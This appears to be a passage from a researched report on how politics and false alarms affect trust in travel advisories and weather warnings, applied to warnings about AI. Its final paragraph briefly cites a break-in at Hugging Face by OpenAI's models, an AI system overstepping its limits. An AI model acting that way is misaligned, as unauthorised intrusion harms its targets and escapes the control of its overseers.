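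Babey may be right, but the index is a poor guide to the risk a traveller faces. It adds up the harm in a whole country, and the US has about 17 times as many people as Mali, so similar totals mean a far smaller risk to any one person in the US. The index also counts past attacks, whereas governments have to warn about future ones, so Mauritania's low score doesn't prove Canada wrong. Babey makes a mistake in his case on American gun crime, too, writing that 89% of US citizens own a firearm, apparently because he misread a figure of 89 guns per 100 people.

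Britain is another problem for the political explanation. Canada advised "a high degree of caution" there because of terrorism, even though Britain is one of its closest allies. If Canada does go easier on allies, it doesn't do so for all of them. The political explanation is what remained after Babey ruled out the alternatives he thought of.

His hurricane example is better because the places he compares faced more similar danger. When Hurricane Irma struck in September 2017, Canada advised against travel to several Caribbean states but, by Babey's account, issued no regional advisory for the southern US, which the same storm hit hard. The difference could still be justified, because a small island with a wrecked airport is harder to leave than Florida.

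Comparing several governments' advisories avoids the need for a perfect measure of danger. *TRAVELWARN-Crawler* (Braun and Oswald, 2025) collects archived advisories from the US, Britain and Australia, which share intelligence, and converts them to one four-level scale. It then pairs updates about the same country that different governments issued within 15 days of each other.

| Governments compared | Matched updates | Same level |
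|---|---|---|
| US and Australia | 890 | 48.5% |
| Britain and US | 2,533 | 33.1% |
| Britain and Australia | 5,299 | 29.3% |
| All three | 1,199 | 16.9% |

Agreement between the US and Australia dropped to just 37.5% when at least one of them had chosen level 3 or 4. Two governments picking at random from four equally common levels would agree 25% of the time.

Disagreement alone doesn't prove bias, however, because governments can set different thresholds for the same warning. Suppose two governments both estimate that a visitor to some country has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed. If one moves to level 3 at 1 in 50,000 and the other at 1 in 10,000, only the first will issue a level 3 warning, even though they agree about the danger and neither is showing favouritism. Braun and Oswald also point to timing, since one government may update its page just before an event and another just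 after it.

Some of the disagreement comes from the scale. British advice doesn't separate levels 1 and 2, and Braun and Oswald put the ambiguous pages at level 2. So Britain will appear to disagree about many safe countries that the US and Australia put at level 1. That probably explains a good part of Britain's low scores, though it can't explain why the US and Australia differ half the time.

Agreement between governments' advisories wouldn't prove honesty either, because allies tend to be friendly with the same countries. Stronger evidence of bias would be disagreements that follow politics, for example if the US were regularly milder than Britain and Australia about countries where it has military bases. Braun and Oswald built their dataset partly so that others could test for such patterns.

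Some evidence suggests that US travel advisory levels mostly follow events. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2024), in *Forecasting High-Level Travel Advisories with Machine Learning for Peace Data*, used data on political events to build models that predict level 3 and 4 advisories up to six months ahead. A steady bias would also be predictable, so this result doesn't rule one out.

On this evidence, most travel advice tracks danger. Politics probably has a small effect, more by making governments lenient towards friendly countries than by leading them to invent threats. A government that was similarly lenient in its AI warnings would stay silent about companies that its economy or armed forces depend on. That silence would be hard to detect, because nobody has an index of AI danger to compare the warnings with.

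### When the named place fights back

Governments on a travel warning list usually complain, partly for economic reasons. The State Department official Michelle Bernier-Toth told The World (2014), a US radio programme, that the American warnings were "a very factual and very objective reflection" of the security situation, but the listed countries tend to disagree.

After a 1994 coup in The Gambia, Britain and the Scandinavian countries issued travel advisories, although the country stayed largely calm. Most of its tourists came from those countries, and tourism made up a tenth of the economy and nearly 15% of employment. Babey cites a 1996 study by Richard Sharpley, Julia Sharpley and John Adams, who found that the advisories devastated the tourist trade, hurt market traders and transport workers, and left the country more exposed to unrest. They compared such advice to an "unofficial trade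 embargo". Unlike a warning about cyberattacks, which can prevent the harm it predicts, these advisories may have made the predicted harm more likely.

After the 2002 Bali bombing, the US, Britain, Australia and then Canada issued advisories covering much of Southeast Asia. Singapore's government objected to being grouped with its neighbours, regional organisations also protested, and Singapore had to spend money persuading tourists that it was safe. Babey treats the warning as plainly unjustified because Singapore had suffered no attack. That seems too harsh, since in December 2001 Singapore had arrested members of Jemaah Islamiyah, the group later responsible for the Bali bombing, over plots against Western targets in the city. The threat was real, but the advisories were too broad to show travellers how Singapore differed from Bali.

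Even an issuer with no trade or alliances to protect faces this pushback. In 2003 the World Health Organization advised against non-essential travel to Toronto because of SARS, a new and often deadly respiratory disease. (Babey dates this to 2007, the year of the article he cites.) Critics said the advice rested on misinformation, and Canadian officials went to Geneva to object. The WHO withdrew it after six days. Babey repeats an estimate that those six days cost the economy 1.13 billion Canadian dollars, but some of that loss must have come from visitors staying away because of the disease itself. The withdrawal doesn't prove that the WHO gave in to pressure, because the WHO could also cite falling case numbers.

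In May 2014, after a series of attacks, Britain advised against all but essential travel to the Kenyan city of Mombasa. Tour operators flew hundreds of customers home, and Kenya's government protested. Britain narrowed the advice in June 2015, by which time the coast had lost a year of business.

The strength of a country's objection to a travel warning is weak evidence that the warning was wrong. In 2018 Canada advised caution in the Bahamas because of crime. The Bahamian foreign ministry replied politely, but the tourism minister, Dionisio D'Aguilar, compared the islands' safety to that of London, Paris and New York and boasted that at least he didn't have to worry about terrorists. The Inter-American Development Bank had recently found that the Caribbean had the world's highest rates of violent crime, and that the Bahamas had the worst in the region.

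Some countries lobby governments that haven't yet issued a warning. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, the US told its citizens to leave Egypt and other countries. Egypt had earned $18 billion from tourism the year before. The New Arab's *Egypt fumes over hits to tourism by US 'Depart Now' warning* reports that Egypt's foreign ministry contacted friendly governments to persuade them to leave their own advice unchanged. This lobbying could do more damage than an angry statement, because careful travellers compare several governments' advice, and the comparison is less informative if one country has lobbied all of them. An AI company unhappy with one country's testers could likewise lobby another's.

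### China's advice against visiting Japan

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about what Japan might do in a conflict over Taiwan. A week later China advised its citizens not to visit Japan in the near future. DW reported that the Chinese embassy said Japanese leaders' remarks had badly damaged the atmosphere for exchanges between the two peoples, and that Chinese citizens faced "significant risks" to their safety and lives. Zhao (2025) reported in *China issues travel advisory urging citizens to avoid Japan* that the notice also cited worsening public safety and attacks on Chinese nationals.

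Japan answered with police figures, which its foreign ministry rarely publishes, as The Star's *Japan’s foreign ministry rebuts China’s assertion of ‘surge in crime’* (2025) noted. Police recorded 28 murders, robberies and arsons with Chinese victims from January to October 2025, down from 35 in the same months of 2024, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Rebuts China’s Claim of Rising Safety Risk in Japan* (2025). The full-year totals were 48 in 2023 and 45 in 2024. The number of Chinese visitors rose from 2.4 million in 2023 to 9.1 million in 2025, according to the Lowy Institute's *How Japan stepped past China’s tourist trap* (2026), so the risk to each visitor almost certainly fell.

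Japan also has an interest in this argument, and its figures leave out ordinary assaults, which may be what the Chinese notice referred to. But the figures are strong evidence against a surge in the most serious crimes.

China kept its advice against visiting Japan but changed the reasons. A January notice added earthquakes to the list of dangers, according to Jiji Press' *China Urges Its Citizens Not to Visit Japan during Lunar New Year*. In April 2026 the embassy cited Japan's overall crime figures, according to Xinhua's *Chinese citizens in Japan urged to stay vigilant over personal safety* (2026). Suspected crimes had risen from 568,000 in 2021 to 774,000 in 2025, and serious ones from 8,821 to 15,086. These figures cover crimes against everyone in Japan, not just Chinese citizens, and the comparison starts in a pandemic year. Part of the rise in serious crime also comes from counting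 more offences, because Japan widened its legal definition of rape in 2023.

China has also used tourism against South Korea and Palau, according to the Lowy Institute. A travel warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if the government would issue it in any serious quarrel, whether or not the destination is dangerous. China's warning should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of how safe Japan is.

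Yet the number of visitors from mainland China collapsed.

| Month | Arrivals from mainland China | Same month a year earlier (approx.) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 330,400 | 604,200 | −45.3% |
| January 2026 | 385,300 | 980,000 | −60.7% |
| July 2026 | 428,200 | 975,000 | −56.1% |
| August 2026 | 418,000 | 1,020,000 | −59.0% |
| September 2026 | 430,800 | 776,000 | −44.5% |
| October 2026 | 379,500 | 716,000 | −47% |

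Part of January's drop came from the timing of the lunar new year holiday, when many Chinese people travel. It began in late January in 2025 but in mid-February in 2026. Hong Kong has the same holiday, and Jiji Press' *Chinese Visitors to Japan Down 60 Pct in Jan* (2026) reports that arrivals from there fell 17.9% in January. If the later holiday reduced mainland arrivals by the same share, the rest of the January drop was about 52%, close to the average for the year so far.

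The later percentages are also a bit misleading. Arrivals stayed around 400,000 a month from July to October, and the percentage changed mainly because arrivals had varied across the same months of 2025. From December 2026, each month will be compared with one after the advisory, so the fall will shrink or vanish even if arrivals don't recover.

Travellers from Hong Kong and Taiwan apparently didn't think Japan was dangerous. 中国侨网's *数据显示：今年1至9月，中国大陆访日人数减少55.5%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Japanese data, gives increases of 7.7% for Hong Kong and 19.1% for Taiwan from January to September. Somebody attacking Chinese people in the street would probably not distinguish them from mainlanders. But people in Taiwan read different news and have little reason to side with Beijing in this quarrel, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether mainlanders stayed away because they thought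 Japan was dangerous.

Airlines played a part. Three Chinese carriers offered refunds or free changes straight after the first notice. The state-run Global Times' *Tourist arrivals from the Chinese mainland to Japan plunge 59% in Aug* (2026) cites a flight-tracking firm that counted 1,120 cancelled flights to Japan that month and found every flight suspended on 18 routes. Weekly scheduled flights between the two countries fell about 53%, almost as much as visitor numbers, but this doesn't show which fell first. Airlines may have cut flights because demand dropped, or they may have cut flights first, perhaps at the state's urging, so fewer people could travel. Fares would help settle this, since they should have risen if many people still wanted the remaining seats.

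Spending is weaker evidence. Global Times' *Chinese visitors to Japan plunge 55.5% in first nine months of 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese visitors' spending fell 39.8% from July to September, while the monthly figures imply that arrivals fell about 54%. The average visitor therefore spent about 30% more than a year earlier. That would make sense if tour operators had cancelled cheap package tours, which they can do in one decision, while better-off independent travellers decided for themselves whether to go. A weaker yen could also explain some of the increase.

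My best guess is that many mainlanders treated the notice as an instruction, and that others had their tour or flight cancelled. A survey could test how many were afraid, but people might not answer frankly about advice from their own government. A warning can change what people do even if they don't believe it. A government that buys AI systems and regulates their makers could likewise ruin a company's sales with a warning that few customers believed, and the lost sales would be evidence of the government's power rather than of the danger.

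The advice had mixed results as a way of hurting Japan. Hotel rates in Osaka, a favourite with Chinese tourists, fell 18.8% in the year to June 2026, while the national average rose 2.1%. But visitors from elsewhere, many of whom spend more per trip, made up for the lost Chinese visitors. Total spending by foreign visitors from January to September rose 1.9% to a record, and Jiji Press's *Foreign Visitors to Japan Hit Record 3.9 M. in Oct* (2026) reports a record number of visitors in October.

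### The warning before Lockerbie

An issuer can also lose trust by warning some people and not others. On 5 December 1988 an anonymous caller told a US diplomatic post in Helsinki that somebody would try to bomb a Pan Am plane flying from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alerted airlines and several embassies. On 13 December the embassy in Moscow passed the warning to its staff, saying that nobody could yet assess how reliable the information was and leaving them to decide whether to change their plans. The flying public had still heard nothing on 21 December, when a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people.

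The embassy was more open than this suggests. Gilbert (2023), its press attaché at the time, recalls in *Pan Am 103 and the Birth of No Double Standard* that his office put the notice up in the embassy cafeteria, where American business people, academics and reporters also ate, which is how the press knew about it. The morning after the bombing, the Moscow bureau chief of ABC News rang to ask whether the notice was still there, and the story led the network's breakfast programme a few hours later.

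People soon alleged that officials had used the warning to save themselves. In 1989 a State Department official told a Senate subcommittee that an analysis of Pan Am's reservations, cancellations and no-shows had not shown this, according to The Herald's *Officials did not cancel trips on Lockerbie flight*. The department was clearing itself, though it at least used an airline's records. It is also unclear whether the caller knew anything. Gilbert writes that nobody has ever fully explained where the call came from, and the bomb went off two days after the two-week period the caller had given. But the complaint didn't depend on the call being genuine, because some Americans had still been given the chance to decide for themselves while the passengers had not.

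In May 1990 a presidential commission reported on the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. A statement in the Congressional Record, *Findings and Recommendations of the Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism* (1990), said that the bombing "may well have been prevented". Later that year Congress passed the *Aviation Security Improvement Act* (US Congress, 1990), which forbids officials to tell only selected travellers about a threat to aviation unless the threat applies only to them. The State Department then extended this principle to other dangers and called it "no double standard". If an embassy warns its staff about a threat that also affects private citizens, it should give those citizens the same or similar information.

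Under the rule, an embassy that warns its staff of a threat must now normally warn the public too. A tourist who can't see the intelligence can therefore infer from an embassy's silence that its staff probably haven't been warned either. But an embassy can also comply by warning nobody. The 2012 manual tells embassies that have just learned of a threat to share it only with those who need to know, partly to avoid breaking the rule before Washington decides what to publish. The rule may even give officials a reason to keep quiet, because a public warning needs clearance and will irritate the host government.

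A similar question applies to the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed to the US government and only partly to the public. A no-double-standard rule would require the companies to tell the public as clearly as they told officials how serious the danger is and what to do about it, but they could keep their methods secret, as embassies do with their intelligence sources. Outsiders can't currently tell whether the public warning was as clear as the one officials received.

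### Does exposed bias cost the issuer anything?

Deep and Johnston (2017), in *Travel advisories*, argue that the travelling public in developed countries generally regards advisories as legitimate, and is often wrong to do so. In their view, many advisories are attempts to destabilise developing countries by disrupting tourism. The paper is conceptual and reasons from earlier literature, so it is more useful for identifying ways to misuse advisories than for estimating how often governments do so. But if the public does trust advisories and governments do often misuse them, then governments have been bending their advice for years without losing much credibility.

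That is plausible, because travellers rarely find out that a warning was biased. Someone who cancels a trip to a safe country never sees how safe it was, and a traveller who visits a friendly country on overly mild advice nearly always comes home unharmed, since even a badly understated risk is usually small for one person on one trip.

To measure how much trust is lost when an advisory turns out to be political, researchers would need to follow the same travellers before and after they learn this, and then see how they treat the next advisory, preferably about a different country. Research on bias has mostly examined whether advisories are accurate. *Travel Warnings Versus Actual Travel Danger* (Beshay, 2017) examines the accuracy of US warnings about Egypt and other countries, and Babey examines that of Canada's. Accuracy doesn't show how much travellers trust the issuer, because a warning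 can be wrong for years before they notice.

China and Japan come closest to a natural test. Yamaguchi (2026), in *External Shocks Looming Over Inbound Tourism*, found that the 2025 drop in Chinese visitors to Japan was comparable to the one in autumn 2012, after Japan nationalised the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. This is weak evidence that travel advisories lose little credibility after people have seen politics affect them, because many of the 2025 tourists were too young to have travelled in 2012, and those who remembered the earlier dispute may have understood both times that the advice was political.

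## What repeated false alarms do to later responses

People warned of a hurricane learn within a day or two whether the warning was right, while travellers rarely learn whether a travel advisory was. Disaster researchers have therefore had a better chance to study whether false alarms weaken an issuer's later warnings, but their results conflict. Older field surveys found little sign of a cry-wolf effect, laboratory experiments usually find a small one, and studies of American tornado warnings contradict each other.

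### Cancelled shocks and hurricanes that missed

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied the effect by threatening people with electric shocks. Participants watched a clock as the announced time approached, and then Breznitz cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear than before, as measured by heart rate and skin conductivity. The drop was larger if the cancelled threat had seemed very likely or if the new threat resembled the old one. Telling people why he had cancelled the shock did not restore their fear.

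Participants in the basic experiment could not avoid the shock, so the experiment measured little besides their fear. A person who is less frightened by a siren may still take shelter. Breznitz thought the effect was too complicated to study outside the laboratory.

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 South Carolina residents at the entrances of big shops. They reported in *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had made the same choice both times.

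If those three figures all describe the same people, about 39% left both times, 21% left only for Fran, and 3% left for Bertha but stayed for Fran. A cry-wolf effect would show up in that 3%. So on this reading, more than nine in ten of the people who evacuated unnecessarily for Bertha in July left again for Fran in September.

The case is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden some loss of confidence in the warnings. One wasted trip is also not much of a history of false alarms, and people could see that the earlier storm had come close because it wrecked the coast of the next state.

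Officials' credibility fared worse than compliance with their orders. When residents named their most reliable source of information, 15–18% chose the Weather Channel and only 6–8% the governor's office. Of those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned official orders. Dow concluded that officials had lost a good deal of credibility, but the researchers talked to people only after the second storm, so they could not show that the false alarms had caused the loss. About a fifth of residents said they would not leave for another hurricane (Dow's conclusions put it at nearly a third), and 81% of them had stayed put for both storms. Most of this group thought their homes were safe, and only a few complained that the government had cried wolf.

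Trainor and colleagues list several other studies of floods, tornadoes and hurricanes that found no cry-wolf effect. Some disaster researchers later called the effect a myth, but two hurricanes and a handful of surveys are too little evidence for that conclusion.

### What happens when people see every outcome

A laboratory experiment can supply what the hurricane survey lacked: many warnings, random assignment and an outcome that everybody sees. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 psychology students each played the manager of a company that salts a town's roads in winter. Salting cost $1,000 a night. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, in which case the company paid a $5,000 penalty. On each of 60 nights, every student saw a temperature forecast, and most also saw a computer's advice on whether to salt.

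Salting costs $1,000 and an untreated freeze costs $5,000, so salting saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the number of false alarms by moving the computer's threshold above or below 20%.

| Computer advises salt at or above | Times it advised salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights it missed | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
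| 10% chance of freezing | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students took the advised action no more often than students without advice would have taken it by chance. When the false-alarm ratio rose from 64% to 68%, students followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the researchers considered this the first significant cry-wolf effect in a controlled experiment on weather decisions, though only a moderate one. Cutting the ratio from 64% to 60% made no significant difference.

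Four percentage points mattered in one direction and not the other, most likely because the advice at the 10% threshold was bad. The computer told students to salt on 56 nights out of 60, including nights when the expected penalty was only $500 or $600. Its advice to salt had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it gave them almost no information. A cry-wolf effect of this sort is a reasonable response to a poor source.

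Half the students who got advice also saw the probability of freezing, and this raised compliance more than reducing false alarms did. With the threshold at 20%, the compliance score was 1.20 for students who saw the probability and 1.11 for those who didn't. Among students who didn't see it, the score stayed at about 1.1 when the false alarm ratio fell from 64% to 60%. (The next section compares ways of stating uncertainty.) The experiment covered only ratios between 53% and 68%, so it can't show what happens when nearly all warnings are false, or when few are.

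A larger gap in accuracy also had a small effect. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran an online game with members of the British public. In each of ten seasons, players received 500 points and a forecast, and stated how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, some players had accurate forecasts, and about 28% of their warnings were false. Others had exaggerated forecasts, which often showed a chance of 60% or more when the true chance was between 15% and 40%, and about 57% of their warnings were false. In the tenth season, everyone's forecasts were accurate.

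Players who had used the exaggerating system paid less for protection when a warning came. They still paid more when the forecast gave a higher probability, and the probability affected their spending much more than their history of false alarms did. A third group, whose system had missed many extreme seasons, later paid more for protection whether or not they had a warning.

People also seem to have become more cautious after misses in the road-salting game. Compliance there dropped at the 40% threshold, when the computer missed 11 of 18 freezing nights. Students who had paid several penalties may have started salting when the computer told them not to, which would count as ignoring its advice.

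*Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) describes a field experiment that found a similar effect among farmers. Those who met false alarms in a forecasting game did worse in later rounds. They were also willing to pay less for an actual weather service, in a procedure that used real money and rewarded them for naming their true price. The second result is more worrying because the false alarms came from the game and the service had made no mistake.

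### Deaths, memories and intentions

The strongest evidence for the effect outside the laboratory comes from data on tornado deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used records of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes do more harm in areas where past warnings were often false. A rise of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio (a typical gap between an area and the average) was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period had cut deaths by 4–11%.

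Simmons and Sutter used casualties to infer whether people took shelter, after controlling for other differences between tornadoes and places. If areas with many false alarms also differ in ways the records don't capture, the analysis would wrongly attribute the effects of those differences to the false-alarm ratio. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues say they ran an experiment because where people live affects the accuracy of the warnings they receive, as well as their income, background risk and many other factors that influence whether they protect themselves.

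Trainor and colleagues, by contrast, compared a county's actual false alarm ratio with what households remembered doing. They estimated that where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household sheltered rather than did nothing were about 39% lower. If the estimate is right, the effect is large: where 50 of every 100 households would otherwise have sheltered, 38 would do so.

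There are good reasons to be careful with this result, and Trainor and colleagues themselves ask for "significant caution" in reading it. The 804 interviews covered 17 weather events, each in a different place, so the researchers had only 17 false alarm ratios to compare, and two or three unusual counties could produce the pattern. Counties with more false alarms also had more tornadoes, and their residents trusted local forecasters less. Only 11% of the households called took part, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, against 13% of those counties' population.

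*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such pattern in a sample five times as large, which combined four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People also thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter.

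That last result probably doesn't mean that false alarms encourage people to shelter. People who go to the basement for every warning will remember more false alarms than people who sleep through the sirens. People who rated warnings as more accurate were also more likely to shelter, and it is hard to explain how believing warnings are less accurate and believing they are more accurate could both make people careful. Some respondents may give high answers to every question. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk Beliefs*, a survey about several kinds of weather emergency, also casts doubt on the idea that false alarms make people see less danger.

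A third tornado survey, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), found the opposite pattern for beliefs about accuracy. People who thought the warning system made many errors, whether false alarms or misses, trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after an imagined warning. Errors could plausibly lead to inaction this way, but the evidence for the last step is only what people expected to do. Misses reduced trust here but made players in the British game spend more, so people could think worse of an issuer and still be more careful.

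*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* matched the false alarm ratios of municipalities on Kyushu, Japan, with a survey of 997 residents. The actual share of flood warnings that were false had no significant relationship with the share people perceived. People who thought more warnings were false were less likely to evacuate. This effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or at ease after a false alarm, perhaps because they saw it as a lucky escape.

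| Study | What the researchers recorded | Actual false alarm ratio | Perceived false alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Decisions in a game | Weakened response when very high | Not measured |
| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | Spending in a game | Weakened response slightly | Not measured |
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | Went with more casualties | Not measured |
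| Trainor and colleagues | Recalled action after a real warning | Went with less action | No effect on action |
| Lim and colleagues | Protective action, as people reported it | No effect | Went with more action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Intentions after an imagined warning | Partly shaped what people perceived | Went with less trust, and so with less action |
| *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* | Evacuation | No link with what people perceived | Went with less evacuation |

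Some of the contradictions between these studies may not be real, because the studies recorded different things. A person can intend to shelter and not do it, or shelter too late and die. Casualty records include people who never heard the warning, and surveys after a tornado leave out the people it killed.

### Why people misjudge the number of false alarms

Most studies that compared actual and perceived false alarm ratios found little or no link between them, though Ripberger and colleagues found a partial one. This weak link matters because an issuer's reputation depends on the errors people think it has made.

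Part of the explanation is that forecasters and households count false alarms differently. Suppose a county gets eight tornado warnings, and a tornado touches down in the warned area during two of them. The official false alarm ratio is 75%. A family ten miles from both tornadoes, judging only by its own street, would call all eight warnings false. Its neighbours, who lost power and part of a fence in five of the storms, might call three of them false, or 38%.

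People tend to think false alarms are rarer than official figures show. Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to rate how common false alarms were in their area from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). Almost 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Most interviews followed a real tornado, which may have made people more forgiving.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of them said the forecasters had lied. About 7% described a siren test or fault, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. In the Kyushu study, most people counted a flood warning as correct if the river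 reached a dangerous level or broke its banks. Residents can therefore count a warning as correct when an official who checks for flooded houses records a false alarm.

In the tornado study, people who blamed the forecaster tended, as one might expect, to think false alarms were more common. That is a simple correlation. A fuller regression, which allowed for trust and other factors, seems to show the opposite, a result Trainor and colleagues found hard to interpret. The sign may be reversed. The same table gives effects for having no children and no emergency plan, so its figure for blaming the forecaster may actually be for people who did not blame the forecaster.

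Trust in local forecasters predicted people's estimates of false alarms better than the forecasters' actual record did. In the regression, people with more trust thought there had been fewer false alarms, whatever the county's actual ratio. Remembering errors could also reduce trust, as Ripberger and colleagues suppose, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. If trust does shape memory, a trusted issuer can be wrong often without losing much credibility, while an issuer that people already dislike will get a worse reputation for false alarms than its record justifies.

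It is unclear how the actual false alarm ratio could change behaviour, as Trainor and colleagues found, without people noticing it. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to estimate the ratio, as drivers slow down at a bad junction without knowing its accident rate. Or perhaps the ratio is correlated with something else about those 17 places that affects behaviour. Lim and colleagues' null result makes the second explanation slightly more likely.

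### Whether an explanation repairs the damage

Emergency planners often recommend explaining a false alarm afterwards. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for a warning research centre at University College London, distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones. Mackie writes that people who understand why an alarm was false will usually respond just as well to the next warning. Mackie also argues that a well-made warning isn't wrong just because nothing happened, in the same way that buying fire insurance isn't a mistake if the house doesn't burn down.

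Experiments give this advice limited support. Explanations did not restore fear in Breznitz's laboratory. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, LeClerc told some students in advance why the computer would often recommend salt on nights that didn't freeze. Neither a mathematical explanation nor a plain account of the long-run savings raised their trust or improved their decisions. Surendra and colleagues gave farmers brief help with understanding probabilities, but the benefits were limited and shrank further when false alarms occurred.

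The two bodies of evidence may be consistent if it matters whether people can check the explanation for a false alarm. Residents of South Carolina could watch a hurricane turn north on television, so they did not have to trust an official's account of why it missed them, whereas Breznitz's participants had only the word of the person who controlled the shocks.

Something like Breznitz's experiment has happened on a larger scale in Carnation, Washington, a town below a dam owned by the city of Seattle. Seattle also runs the sirens that would warn of a collapse, and they have gone off by mistake repeatedly. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor, Jim Ribail, drove up to the evacuation site every time and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said that at the next alarm she would probably wait and try to find out whether it was real. This is one town and not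 a survey, and some people may have learned within minutes that the alarm was false. But as in the laboratory cases, the same people got the same warning from the same source and found out each time that it was wrong.

Politics can also affect how people explain a false alarm. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick describe two cases from New Zealand in 2026. In April, a mayor refused to join neighbouring councils in declaring an emergency before a cyclone and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. In June, hundreds of people in Wellington left their homes because of forecasts of huge waves. The waves came but did limited damage, and people asked whether the authorities had overreacted. Eaves and colleagues call the result "institutional trust fatigue". They think people generally keep responding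 if they understand the basis for a warning, and they want public reviews after each event. Neither case shows that anyone ignored a later warning, so the term describes a concern more than a finding.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI warnings

False alarms seem to do most harm when the same people hear many warnings of the same danger from the same source, lose something each time they obey, soon see what happened, and have little other information. The road-salting game had all of these features. In a hurricane, people do have other information, because they can look at the storm's track and judge each warning on its merits, and the old hurricane surveys found that false alarms had little effect.

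Among the audiences for AI warnings, security teams at hospitals, banks and water companies are most like the road-salters. They get frequent warnings about attacks, and acting on one may mean taking a system offline for a night. But the students in the game could see from the thermometer whether it had frozen overnight, even if they had salted the road. A security team that repairs a weakness and then suffers no attack can't tell whether the warning was a false alarm or the repair prevented an attack.

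The public hears about few AI events it could check, and many AI warnings have no end date, so they never become false alarms the way a tornado warning does when it expires. The closest comparison among natural hazards is Los Angeles, where scientists warned in 1976 that a great earthquake might be near. The sociologist Ralph Turner expected people to become cynical as they waited but found that they became less sceptical, which is mildly encouraging for those who issue undated warnings. After warnings of an H5N1 bird flu pandemic in the 2000s, however, some New Zealanders who had taken them seriously were ridiculed by people they knew when bird flu proved less serious than predicted. Both dangers were familiar, and hardly anyone suspected seismologists of exaggerating earthquake risk for their own gain.

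No agency keeps an official count of AI warnings that came true, so people's beliefs about the record are even less constrained by evidence than their beliefs about tornado warnings. If trust shapes these beliefs, people who dislike AI companies will remember more false alarms than there were, and people who admire them will remember fewer. The first error should be more common, because polls show that the public distrusts AI companies. Researchers could test this by giving people a list of past AI warnings, asking which came true, and comparing the answers with their trust in the issuers and with the actual record, though that record would be hard to compile. A later section covers the AI warnings that critics already call false alarms.

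AI companies also can't expect the benefit of the doubt that a weather service gets. Even the National Weather Service has listeners who think a false alarm means that somebody lied. When an AI company's warning turns out to be a false alarm, listeners can also suspect that the company wanted attention or customers. None of the experiments included such a motive. The British game came closest because its exaggerated forecasts resembled those of a source that gains from alarm, but players had no reason to suspect anybody of profiting. The small effect found there therefore probably underestimates the effect for a company with an obvious stake. Carnation may be a better guide because the owner of the hazard there also issues the warnings.

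A false alarm from one issuer might also hurt the credibility of others. People hear AI warnings from companies, agencies, campaigners and journalists, often in the same week, and may not remember who predicted what. Mackie's doctoral thesis, *Warning fatigue* (2014), followed Australians at risk from bushfires through the 2011–12 fire season. It suggests that media stories during the winter may have tired people of the subject before the official warnings began. If the same happens with AI, exaggerated press stories could weaken the response to a cyber agency's warnings. But the number of tornado warnings made no difference to protective action in the surveys by Lim and colleagues, so frequent warnings alone may do little harm. Breznitz's finding about similar threats suggests that the damage should stay mostly within one kind of danger, and that a failed forecast about cyberattacks would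 hurt the next cyber warning more than a warning about biological weapons. Nobody seems to have tested these effects with AI warnings.

Misses may also matter more for AI than for weather. If people treat AI like the weather in the British game, an incident that nobody had warned of, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, should make them take later warnings more seriously. But a company that fails to warn about its own model, unlike a forecaster who mistakenly misses a tornado, may have kept quiet on purpose, so when it next issues a warning, listeners will have to wonder why it chose to speak.

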